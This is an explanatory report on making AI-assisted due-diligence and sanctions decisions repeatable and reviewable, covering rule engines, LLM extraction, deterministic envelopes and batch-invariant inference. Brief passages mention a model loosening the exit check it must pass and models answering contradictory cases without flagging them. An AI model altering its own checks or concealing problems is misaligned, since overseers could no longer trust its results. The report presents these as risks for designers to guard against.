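# Determinism and Human Review as Safeguards in AI-Assisted Decisions with Serious Consequences

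## AI-assisted decisions and the two safeguards

An AI-assisted decision is one that an organisation bases partly on a computer model's output. Banks use models to screen new customers, welfare agencies use them to select claims for investigation, and hospitals use them to read scans. "Model" here means a machine-learned system, now often a large language model, which is software that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. The model is usually only one part of a pipeline, the full sequence of steps from the incoming file to the recorded decision, which also relies on written rules and people.

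Engineers, managers and regulators commonly propose two safeguards against mistakes in such pipelines. One is to make the process repeatable, so that the same file leads to the same result no matter who runs it or when. The other is to have a person approve the result before it takes effect. The two safeguards address different problems, and an organisation can easily have either without the other.

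### What makes a decision consequential

A decision is consequential if it changes someone's legal position, if a mistake can cause a large loss, or if nobody can easily undo it. Legislators have mostly looked at the effect on the person concerned. *Human Agency and Oversight* restates the test in European data-protection law, which is whether an automated decision has legal effects on someone or affects them to a similar degree. Colorado's first AI law had a comparable test. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the 2026 replacement is looser, because a decision now need only relate to a person's access to, or eligibility for, something in a covered domain. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, those domains include jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Such statutory lists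 are only a rough guide to which decisions deserve care. Colorado's statute excludes anti-money-laundering and sanctions controls, for example, although a company that cannot get a bank account may be in as much trouble as one that cannot get a loan.

The organisation making the decision can also suffer losses. In August 2025 the Dutch central bank fined the online bank Bunq €2.6 million for weak anti-money-laundering controls, including poor follow-up of transaction alerts, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *automating financial crime compliance*. Bunq has reportedly objected to the fine.

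Reversibility determines when a check has to happen. A bank can reopen a wrongly closed account, but it can rarely recover money that a customer has already moved abroad. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) write that if nobody can reverse or compensate for the effect of a software action, the control may have to come before the action.

### A company check from documents to decision

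Due diligence means investigating a customer, supplier or acquisition target before committing to it. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) sets out what customer checks by banks in the European Union must cover. It applies from 10 July 2027 (Capgemini, 2026). Suppose a trading company asks one of these banks for an account.

The bank first needs documents showing the company's legal form and name, its registered address, the country where it was created, the names of its legal representatives and, where available, its registration and tax numbers. It also has to confirm that whoever submits the application is authorized to act for the company. A model can read the certificates and fill in the fields.

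Ownership usually takes more work. The bank has to find the beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control the company. The regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent and counts indirect holdings, which the bank calculates by multiplying the stakes along each chain of companies and adding the results. A separate rule applies where an owner controls a company in the chain, for instance with more than half of its shares. For example, a woman might own 45 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the customer, with no controlling owner at either level. This gives her 18 per cent of the customer, which is below the threshold. If she also owns 40 per cent of another firm with a 20 per cent stake in the customer, she gains another 8 per cent, and her total of 26 per cent makes her a beneficial owner. A model that misses the second firm in an annex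 will reach the wrong answer even if the rest of its calculation is right. The bank also has to look for control by means other than shares and compare its findings with the official ownership register.

The bank then asks what the account is for, including the expected amounts, the source and destination of the money, and the line of business. Next, it compares names with official sanctions lists. For a company, the bank must also establish whether a sanctioned person controls the company or holds more than 50 per cent of it. The bank also searches for politically exposed persons, meaning people who hold or have held prominent public office, together with their families and close associates.

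The Wolfsberg Group's *Negative News Screening FAQs*, guidance from an association of international banks, distinguishes news searches from list-based screening and says there is no single agreed way to do them. A bank has to decide which sources it trusts, which offences it cares about, and whether to raise an alert on an allegation or only on a charge or conviction. Alerting on allegations produces more alerts, many of which may be of little value. Ordinary search engines are a further weakness because they are not designed to assess financial crime and may rank the most relevant article low.

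*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an automated system that searches the web for a name, takes the top ten results, extracts their text and picks out the most relevant passages. A language model then scores each document from 0 to 1 on whether it describes the right person, how negative it is, and how risky the reported activity is. The model weighs the accumulated evidence and gives an overall score with a written justification. With three commercial models, people on the US sanctions list averaged between 0.73 and 0.86, and people with presumably clean records averaged below 0.03. The gap is wide, but the clean group consisted of prolific computer scientists, whose search results are probably easier to interpret than those of an obscure trader with a common surname. The averages also do not show how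 many individuals would fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

After these steps, the pipeline produces a recommendation, which in the simplest design is either to clear the file or to flag it for closer investigation. A flagged file can still be cleared. The Wolfsberg Group, for example, describes a bank that finds laundering allegations against a company's owners, investigates, and satisfies itself that they are false.

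The bank can accept the customer, refuse it, or ask for more information. It must refuse if it cannot complete the required checks, and it must keep a record of all its decisions, including refusals, and the reasons for them. For a politically exposed person, the law requires senior management's approval whether or not any AI took part. If an AI system took part in a decision to accept or refuse, the regulation also calls for "meaningful human intervention".

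### Determinism and what it leaves open

A process is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input, version and settings. Mandl and colleagues write a deterministic step as

$$s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state of the case before step $k$, $x_k$ is the new input, and $f_k$ is the fixed procedure that turns them into the next state. The formula is demanding. If the supplier updates the model, $f_k$ has changed. If a news search returns different pages on Tuesday than it did on Monday, $x_k$ has changed, which is why Chernakov and colleagues can store search results and reuse them across experiments. Language models as companies usually run them can fail the test even with everything apparently held fixed, for technical reasons such as the way servers group requests.

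Repeatability measures how often repeated runs of the same case agree. It can be evidence that a process is deterministic, but it cannot prove it. A process with a 5 per cent chance of departing from its usual answer on each run will still give that answer ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

Repeatability also depends on which output is compared across runs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran language-model agents repeatedly on synthetic compliance and data-handling tasks. The agents could call tools, such as a database lookup, before answering. One configuration for data handling repeated its decision across all trials on 84 per cent of cases but repeated its sequence of tools on only 26 per cent. In some compliance cases, the tools stayed the same while the decision changed. A bank that reports "84 per cent repeatable" therefore needs to say whether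 it means the decision or the sequence of tools.

Determinism, accuracy, explainability and traceability are separate properties, and a process can have any one of them without the others. People often assume that a deterministic process also has the other three.

| Property | Meaning | A process with this property only |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same output for the same input, version and settings | A frozen, opaque model that learned from wrongly labelled files and keeps no log: a company gets the same bad score every time |
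| Accuracy | The output is usually right | A veteran analyst who goes by instinct, takes no notes and would decide some borderline files differently next week |
| Explainability | A person can understand why this output came about | A clerk who flags customers by drawing lots and throws away the slips: everyone understands the reason, and it is worthless |
| Traceability | A record shows which inputs, settings and steps led to the output | A language model whose answers vary, are often wrong and come without usable reasons, but with every prompt, document and version on file |

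Mistaking repeatability for accuracy is the most harmful confusion in practice. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time. Perfect agreement between runs then looks reassuring. But accuracy does bring some repeatability. On yes-or-no questions, a process that is always right always gives the same answer to the same question, and a less accurate one can vary only on the cases it sometimes gets wrong.

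Auditors need traceability more than any other property. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), about a system that chooses how to help struggling students, says that a deterministic decision path provides a complete and reproducible audit trail. This is slightly overstated, because an auditor can re-run a function only if someone kept its inputs. Conversely, Mandl and colleagues argue that a process can be traceable even if it can't be repeated exactly, provided that the record explains how the accepted result was produced and why it passed.

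### Human-in-the-loop, sign-off and the later checks

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must act before a decision takes effect. Sign-off is the most formal version, in which a named person must record their approval. Other sources use the term more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also applies it to people who give feedback or label data, though a decision can take effect without either activity.

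*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review step in software as one that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The pause is essential. If a system requests approval only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the request notification rather than control. Even with a pause, a reviewer may approve the action without thinking it through. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility in language-model applications, therefore distinguishes formal sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. The reviewer also needs the power to override the system's recommendation.

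Several other arrangements involve people and go by similar names. A quick way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. Under a sign-off rule, the decision waits until the person acts, whereas a monitored system's decision goes ahead unless the person steps in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat this as a difference in kind. For them, the person "in the loop" is a necessary part of the process that produces the decision, while the person "on the loop" stands outside that process and can correct it. They reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role, so on their account someone who clicks "approve" on every file without judging it is not an overseer. Most legal and commercial writing uses the word less strictly, but the warning against approval without judgment is fair.

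Sample checks come later still, after the decisions have taken effect, so the reviewer learns mainly how well the process is working. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this kind of periodic review asynchronous. Appeals are started by the person affected. Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses the example of online platforms where software removes a post and a member of staff looks at it only after a complaint. The human review in Colorado's new law is also an appeal, since a consumer can request it only after an adverse outcome. In due diligence, appeals can reveal that a bank has wrongly refused a company, which has every reason to complain, but not that it has wrongly accepted a money launderer, who will keep quiet.

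### What each safeguard is for, in numbers

Repeatability lets other people check the process. If an auditor reruns last year's file through a deterministic process and gets a different answer, something in the input, the version or the settings must have changed, and the auditor can look for it. If the process isn't deterministic, the difference may be due to chance. Review lets someone stop a wrong result in a particular file, perhaps because they know something that the pipeline did not account for, but an outsider learns little from it about how the process treats everyone else.

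An invented example illustrates the difference. A bank checks 10,000 company customers a year, and 200 of them have something the bank would refuse them for if it knew, such as a hidden owner under sanctions. The AI flags 180 of these and wrongly clears 20. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 sound companies.

| | Disqualifying fact | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the file | 180 | 490 | 670 |
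| AI clears the file | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 20 are false clearances, cases that the system passes but should have stopped. The 490 are false alarms. The AI is right on 9,490 files, or 94.9 per cent, but a system that cleared everybody would be right on 98 per cent. A single accuracy figure is nearly useless here because the two kinds of error have such different consequences.

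If this pipeline were perfectly deterministic, rerunning the whole year would produce the same table, with the same 20 companies wrongly cleared. An auditor could study those errors and the bank could fix their cause, but only after somebody had found them.

False clearances are hard for reviewers to find. Of the 670 flagged files, 180 have a real problem, or roughly one in four, so a person who works through them regularly sees both correct and mistaken flags. A reviewer who reads only flagged files will never see a false clearance, because those are among the 9,330 cleared files, of which 20 are wrong, or about 1 in 467. A random sample of 100 cleared files would contain at least one of them only about one time in five. A reviewer who had to sign off every cleared file, at 20 a day, would go 23 working days on average between wrong files, and the machine's recommendation would be correct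 on every file in between. It is hard to stay alert under those conditions, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence contradicts it.

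## Dividing the work between rules, a model and a person

The designer of a pipeline has to choose whether written rules, a model or a person does each step. A bank can use rules throughout, or have a model extract the facts and then apply rules to them. It can also have a model propose a decision and test the proposal before it takes effect, or use a model once to write a program that then runs unchanged. People are involved in all of these designs, at least to write the rules and handle the files that the rest of the pipeline can't. Most pipelines combine methods, because the method that suits reading a shareholder list rarely suits the calculation that follows.

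### Rules alone

Rules work well once the facts are in a fixed form. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, note that computer scientists turned the British Nationality Act into a working logic program as early as 1986. Such a program is deterministic and takes little computing power to run, and a lawyer can check it line by line.

The hardest part is usually extracting the facts from the documents. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern-matching rules with a language model on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and layouts from hundreds of vendors. The rules extracted 20.3 per cent of the key fields correctly, and the model extracted 80.0 per cent. (The paper calls this an 80-point gap, but it is about 60.) The rules did worst on customer names and amounts of money, at around 10 per cent each. Due diligence files pose a similar problem because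 every country's company register has its own layout, and a rule written for one extract may extract nothing from the next.

### A model for the facts, rules for the decision

The obvious compromise is to have a model extract the facts of a case and a program apply the rules to them. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared this with leaving everything to the model, using 100 invented American tax cases in which an answer had to be right to the dollar. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the statute and the case and calculated the tax itself, it got 48 cases right and 52 wrong. When it only translated the facts into a formal language, and a program applied rules that people had already written out from the statute, the system got 87 right and 8 wrong. It gave no answer in the other 5 because the program did not run properly.

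The comparison slightly favors the divided system, because the model also received five similar cases with correct solutions when translating, and somebody had to write those solutions as well as the rules. The difference was smaller with the newer GPT-5, which got 76 cases right on its own and 86 with the rules, although its wrong answers still fell from 24 to 9.

If models keep improving, accuracy will probably become an even weaker reason to use rules, but stability should remain a good reason for longer. Simpson and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 68 scenarios based on an invented spacecraft certification law, in which exceptions had their own exceptions. In March 2026 the model got seven of them wrong, and when the researchers ran each of those seven another ten times, all 70 answers were wrong. By April its error rate on the set had dropped from 10 to 1.5 per cent,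 although the model's name had not changed. This was an improvement, but a bank that had tested the model in March would no longer have known how it behaved. A written rule changes only when someone at the bank changes it. Simpson and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because their company, Aethis, built the rule engine they compare with the models.

Trooskens and colleagues illustrate the divided design with a health insurance example, covering a class of drugs used against diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar value, the body mass index, and whether earlier treatments have failed. Fixed code then approves the drug for anyone with diabetes, and for anyone with a body mass index of at least 30 whose earlier treatments failed. It refuses everyone else. An auditor can trace each refusal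 to a line of code, but the decision can still be wrong if the model filled in a field incorrectly. The written specification requires a check that the body mass index lies between 10 and 100. The code printed with it instead checks the blood-sugar value, which the approval rule never uses. The code is only an illustration, and the missing check may be in the extraction step. But a range check would not catch a misread diagnosis, because that field is only a yes or no.

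### A worked example: the 50 Percent Rule

A rule in American sanctions law suits this design well. A blocked person is someone whose property Americans must freeze. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a company is also blocked if blocked persons, alone or together, own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly.

Suppose a company has four direct shareholders. A and B, who are both blocked, hold 30 and 25 per cent, while C and D, who are not blocked, hold 35 and 10 per cent. The model extracts the names and stakes from the share register, and a matching step compares the names with the sanctions list. The fixed rule then adds up the blocked stakes and blocks the company because they total 55 per cent. An analyst looking for a single majority owner might have cleared the company, since neither A nor B reaches 50 per cent alone.

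The table shows what happens if the extraction or the matching goes wrong. It also includes a simple safeguard, a test that all the stakes add up to 100.

| What goes wrong | Blocked stakes | All stakes | The rule's result | Does the 100 per cent test stop the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 100 | Block | No |
| The model reads B's 25 as 15 | 45 | 90 | Clear | Yes |
| The model swaps the stakes of B and D | 40 | 100 | Clear | No |
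| The matching step misses B's name on the list | 30 | 100 | Clear | No |
| The model reads B's 25 as 35 | 65 | 110 | Block | Yes |

The rule works correctly in every row, but three rows would end in a false clearance without the extra test, and two still do with it. Rerunning the rule on the stored figures gives the same wrong answer. In the last row the company is blocked either way, so the misreading doesn't affect the decision, though the test still takes someone a few minutes.

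How often such errors happen depends heavily on what the model has to extract. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) reports F1 scores for commercial register entries in three languages. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of items in the text that the system found. For people's names, the score was 1.000 in French, 0.963 in German and 0.966 in Italian. Scores for companies and for the relations between the parties varied more. This is a problem for an ownership rule, which depends on who owns what as well as who is mentioned.

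Matching names is difficult because some owners do not want a match. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of how well software matches records on sanctions lists, notes that people hide their ownership by using shell companies and by spelling their names differently from country to country. A bank that moves the decision into a rule should therefore use some of the effort it saves to check the facts the rule uses.

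### Letting the model propose a decision

Some steps resist this division. Nobody can write a complete rule for whether a newspaper article is about the customer or a namesake, or whether a company's account of its business makes sense. Here the model has to propose a conclusion, and the bank has to decide when it may rely on one. Mandl and colleagues have a design for this, which they call a deterministic envelope:

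$$s^- \longrightarrow B \longrightarrow G \longrightarrow s^+$$

The first term, $s^-$, is the accepted input state, which for a news search might be the customer file after the ownership check. Before the run, the bank decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions the result must meet. It also records the prompt, the model version and the settings. All of this stays fixed during the run.

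$B$ is the region where variation is allowed. The model may search in any order, open different articles and discard drafts. Its output there is working material that no later step may use.

$G$ is the exit check, a fixed test that the result must pass before it can take effect. It can include format checks, business rules, evidence requirements and a person's approval. If the result passes, it becomes $s^+$, the accepted output state, and the next step can start from it. If it fails, the file stays as it was.

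The model must not be able to alter the conditions of the exit check, or it could loosen the test it has to pass. Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a programming task in which one condition is that the acceptance tests are unchanged.

The design doesn't require two runs to produce the same text. Two results $y$ and $y'$ count as equivalent if they agree on every property that the next step uses:

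$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

$\pi$ picks out those properties and ignores the rest. Two news reports with different wording are equivalent if the next step uses only the risk rating and both rate the customer "low". In the sanctions example, blocked stakes of 55 and 65 per cent are equivalent if the next step depends only on whether the company must be blocked, but not if the bank copies the percentages into a report to the authorities. Choosing $\pi$ therefore takes judgment, and Mandl and colleagues admit that they have no general method for it. If the bank leaves out a property that later matters, the envelope offers no protection.

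Two runs can both pass the exit check and still decide differently. Suppose the check for a news search requires a rating of low, medium or high, a written reason, and a stored article behind every factual claim. One run finds an old fraud allegation, classes it as weak and rates the company "low". Another finds the same article, classes it as serious and rates the company "high". Both results meet every condition, so the bank may accept the company as a customer or investigate it, depending on which run it got. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge this. The envelope ensures that a result is admissible under the stated conditions, but not that another run would produce the same one.

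They suggest several remedies. The bank can limit how much the model's answers vary, for instance by giving it a fixed set of articles and asking specific questions. It can move part of the reasoning into rules, so that the model only reports whether there was a criminal charge and a rule turns that answer into a rating. It can also compare several runs, or add human review where the stakes are high.

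In the tax experiment, Jurayj and colleagues also tested a version of the divided system that accepted an answer only if two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed, and otherwise left the case to a tax expert. Out of 100 cases, wrong answers fell from 8 to 5 and right answers from 87 to 81, while cases left to the expert rose from 5 to 14. Requiring agreement between the divided system and the model's own direct calculation eliminated the wrong answers but left 53 cases to the expert. Two runs of the same method evidently share some mistakes that two different methods do not.

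An exit check of the result alone will also miss problems in the input. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into tax cases, such as a couple who file jointly in one sentence and separately in another. The models were explicitly allowed to give no answer, but the four that were best at ordinary cases still returned the answer to the original, uncontradicted case 63 to 76 per cent of the time, without indicating a problem. When asked in a separate call whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions.

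Using that second call as a gate lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. That loss seems well worth accepting for a bank whose register extract and shareholder agreement name different owners. But the gate is also a model, and will sometimes miss a conflict for the same reason the first call did. Mandl and colleagues leave open how far anyone can rely on a probabilistic exit check.

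The paper generally recommends using a model where its result is easier to check than to produce. If checking is just as hard, the exit check amounts to a person's judgment and the model is only an assistant. For results that are hard to check and have irreversible effects, the paper recommends either human approval or no model during the run. The advice is sensible, but nobody has yet tested the envelope in practice, and the paper's worked example comes from software development.

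### Using the model once, to write the program

Many steps in due diligence repeat the same logic thousands of times. In a paper whose lead authors work for the software company XY.AI Labs, Trooskens and colleagues propose "compiled AI", in which a model writes the code for such steps once and the code then runs without the model. The model receives a written specification and produces short functions, usually 20 to 50 lines, that fit into tested templates. The code then goes through four stages of validation. The first checks for security holes, the second checks for errors in syntax and data types, the third runs the code on test cases in an isolated environment, and the fourth compares its output with known correct answers. If the code fails a stage, the system sends the errors back to the model and asks for a new version.

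The researchers tried this on 400 tasks in which the software had to choose the right function and fill in its parameters from a request in ordinary language. It completed 384. The other 16 failed the comparison with known answers, before deployment. All the programs had passed the syntax and execution stages, so without that last comparison the 16 would have run without errors and returned wrong values. A bank that wants to use this method needs a good set of solved cases, preferably one the model has not seen.

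The finished programs gave the same output every time, compared with 95 per cent repeatability when the model handled each request itself. They also became cheaper after about 17 uses, because writing a program took 9,600 tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge, while each direct request took 552. A drawback for auditors is that the generated code was harder to follow than code written by people. Its average complexity score was 23.8, against 8 for human code, on a measure that counts the possible paths through a program.

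Trooskens and colleagues kept the model for reading the fields on the invoices, where fixed patterns had failed, and compiled only the steps around it. This version matched the model alone on key fields and did better on individual invoice lines, at 80.4 against 74.5 per cent. It is in effect the design in which a model extracts and rules decide, except that a model also wrote the rules. It has the same weakness, because a format check will reject a date in the amount field but accept a plausible amount that the model made up.

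Simpson and colleagues use a similar method for legal rules. A model drafts the rules from the source text, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical conditions, applies them to each case. They argue that this moves the uncertainty from the individual decision to the drafted rules, where experts can examine it. That seems right. A model that handles each file may misapply a rule to one customer and not the next, whereas a mistake in a drafted rule affects every customer the rule covers. Someone is more likely to notice that mistake, and one correction fixes it for future cases, but by then the bank may have made the same error hundreds of times.

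Simpson and colleagues report a perfect score for their engine on 225 scenarios. As they explain, the score follows from running the rules exactly as written, so it cannot show that the rules state the law correctly. Their results on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks, are more informative. The engine was significantly more accurate there than each of three leading models.

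### What fixed steps do for repeatability

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested whether every constraint on a model makes its behaviour more repeatable. It used two invented tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 clauses of a contract. Two fairly small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, carried out each task 100 times under each of three conditions. In the first, they worked freely. In the second, they had to follow a fixed sequence of four steps with one permitted tool per step, while software checked the output of each step and allowed a limited number of retries. The third added a check on the model's plan before it could use any tool.

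The main measure was the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common record for that task, model and condition.

| Task | Model | Free | Fixed steps and tools | Fixed steps, tools and validated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loan losses | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

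Fixed steps and tools alone gave mixed results. Gemma improved from 0.42 to 0.55 on the loans but fell from 0.56 to 0.38 on the contract. Qwen also got worse on the contract, and its small gain on the loans could have been due to chance.

Dhage then examined the parts of the records separately. When a run succeeded, the tools, steps and final outputs hardly varied in any condition, but the plan that each model wrote before starting did. One run might call a step "load_document" and the next "Load Document", and the strict comparison counted them as different. The apparent gains and losses therefore depended largely on which phrasing happened to be most common among 100 runs. In Mandl and colleagues' terms, Dhage's $\pi$ was too fine because it included a property that no later step used.

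In the third condition, the model had to list its planned steps and tools in a set format. Software compared the list with the permitted sequence and prompted the model again if the two didn't match. Three of the four combinations then reached 1.000. Qwen reached 0.980 on the loans because in two runs it failed to call a tool even after several attempts. Dhage gives 1.000 for all four in the abstract, which the detailed results contradict.

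Part of this gain comes from the method itself. Once a plan passes, the software records the standard list of steps instead of the model's own text, which removes differences in wording from the record even if the model behaves no more consistently. Only one plan could pass, because each of the four fixed steps had one permitted tool, so an ordinary program could have supplied the plan. The experiment is more useful as a warning about measurement than as proof that plan checks make models predictable. If a bank's repeatability drops after it adds a control, it should first find out which part of the record changed.

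With the plan check, Gemma took 47 per cent longer on the loans and 41 per cent longer on the contract than when it worked freely, while Qwen was 14 and 25 per cent faster. Dhage suspects that Gemma needed more attempts to produce a valid plan, but did not measure this. None of these controls remove the technical causes of variation inside the model itself.

### Cases that the rules did not foresee

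The main objection to making rules final is that the people who write them can only cover the situations they thought of. Law also contains standards, such as "reasonable", that deliberately leave room for judgment. A programmer who has to turn such a standard into code usually replaces it with a threshold.

Sanctions law illustrates the problem because it now combines a bright-line test with one that requires judgment. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says a benefit of the 50 Percent Rule is that it has effectively served as a bright line. In March 2026, OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, made that line less clear with its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), which concerns blocked persons who give up property on paper but keep an interest in it. The guidance lists warning signs, including a sale on commercially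 unreasonable terms, a transfer to a relative, and a transfer close to the date of the sanctions. No sign is decisive, alone or together with others, and the reader has to consider all the circumstances. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but a bank would be unwise to ignore it.

Suppose a programmer treats any price below 80 per cent of market value as commercially unreasonable. An evader who learns the threshold can avoid an alert by selling to his cousin at 81 per cent, while an honest owner who had to sell quickly at 75 per cent will trigger one. Adding points for each warning sign would be somewhat less crude, but it would still assign fixed weights where OFAC deliberately gives none. A model can weigh the circumstances more flexibly, but its results may vary from one run to the next.

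Rules can send such cases to a person instead of deciding them, provided a plain fact can show that a case is difficult. OFAC recommends looking for the warning signs when there is information that a blocked person previously held an interest in the property. A rule can test for that quite well, and if any former shareholder is on the sanctions list, the file goes to an analyst, who judges whether the sale was genuine. Mandl and colleagues similarly recommend that models be free to stop and request review when a requirement is ambiguous or the evidence is insufficient, because a model that has to produce a result is likely to guess.

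The reply is weaker for cases that nobody foresaw. Some of these match no rule, so the outcome depends on what the programmer wrote for "everything else". The health-insurance code described above refuses the drug, so its programmers decided the unforeseen cases in advance, perhaps without noticing, when they could just as easily have sent them to a doctor. Other unforeseen cases fit an existing rule and get the wrong result. If the former owner's name appears nowhere in the file, a company with no blocked shareholders on paper passes the 50 Percent Rule, and nothing triggers a human review.

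## Making the model's output repeatable

Most of a pipeline's variation comes from the steps that involve a language model, and it has several sources that each need a different remedy. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from the server's arithmetic, changes to the hardware, software or model, and differences in the documents that reach the model.

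### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less likely token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. A company can also keep the randomness but fix the seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random numbers, so that every run makes the same draws.

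Several companies that host models on their own servers have withdrawn the temperature setting. Google's developer documentation tells customers to remove it from requests to the newest Flash models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* explains that the service ignores the value if customers leave it in. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for one of Anthropic's models. This is worse for a bank than an error message, because the bank's settings file may still contain "temperature 0" long after the setting has stopped having any effect.

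### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even where temperature zero works, the probabilities themselves can shift slightly between runs. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains the rounding with numbers that keep only three significant digits. Under that limit, take the sum of 1000, 4, 4 and 4, first from left to right and then in two halves:

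$$((1000+4)+4)+4 \;\rightarrow\; 1000$$

$$(1000+4)+(4+4) \;\rightarrow\; 1000+8 \;\rightarrow\; 1010$$

In the first line, every addition gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000. In the second, the two small numbers are added first to make 8. Adding the large number then gives 1008, which rounds up to 1010. The exact answer is 1012.

The order in which the server adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel, and the server processes several customers' requests together as a batch. If the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between cores and combines the partial results. If the bank sends the same request on a busy morning and a quiet evening, the server may add the numbers in a different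 order each time.

The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. After that the two texts differ, and they tend to drift further apart because the model bases each new token on the text so far.

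Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's output varies mainly because the batch changes, rather than because cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is the common explanation. The calculations used to generate text give identical results if the whole batch is identical, but a customer controls only one request in it. Engineers can prevent this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance.

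To test the fix, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large language model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Without it, the model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were the same.

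The fix made the server slower. In a separate test on one GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60 per cent longer than normal, though the lab had not put much effort into making it fast.

### Deterministic modes in open serving software

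Two widely used open programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added batch-invariant modes, though vLLM's was still in beta in October 2026. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested vLLM's mode on work that resembles due diligence. The model read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a given requirement. It returned a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and supporting quotations.

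Eight senders working at the same time submitted each of 70 such prompts five times to Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. With the batch-invariant mode on, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run that handled one request at a time. With the mode off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. The mode lengthened the run by 18 per cent, much less than in the first tests at Thinking Machines Lab. Suzuki's employer sells the pipeline in which this model runs, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

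The mode doesn't support every model, and one of the three Suzuki tried would not run in it. Outputs can also vary in this mode if the server has the wrong settings. vLLM limits how many tokens it processes in one step and splits longer prompts into chunks. When Suzuki lowered this limit from 16,600 tokens to 4,096 and ran eight assessments at once, two runs differed from the reference on 114 and 122 of 776 outputs, though the label changed on only 6 and 8 of them. With one assessment at a time, the lower limit changed nothing. A bank should therefore test repeatability under a realistic load, since the problem may not appear on a lightly used test server.

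### Generating first and verifying afterwards

A single request that needs batch invariance also slows down all the others in its batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues measured this in SGLang in *LLM-42* (2026). A batch of eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer.

LLM-42 avoids this by generating text the fast way and then checking it before the user sees it. Suppose the model has a confirmed token and quickly proposes three more. A second pass of the same model then recalculates all the positions at once. This pass always has the same size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If it produces the same three tokens, the system accepts them. If the first matches but the second differs, the system keeps the first, replaces the second with the verified token, discards the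 third and resumes from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results from the fast pass, which could otherwise affect later tokens.

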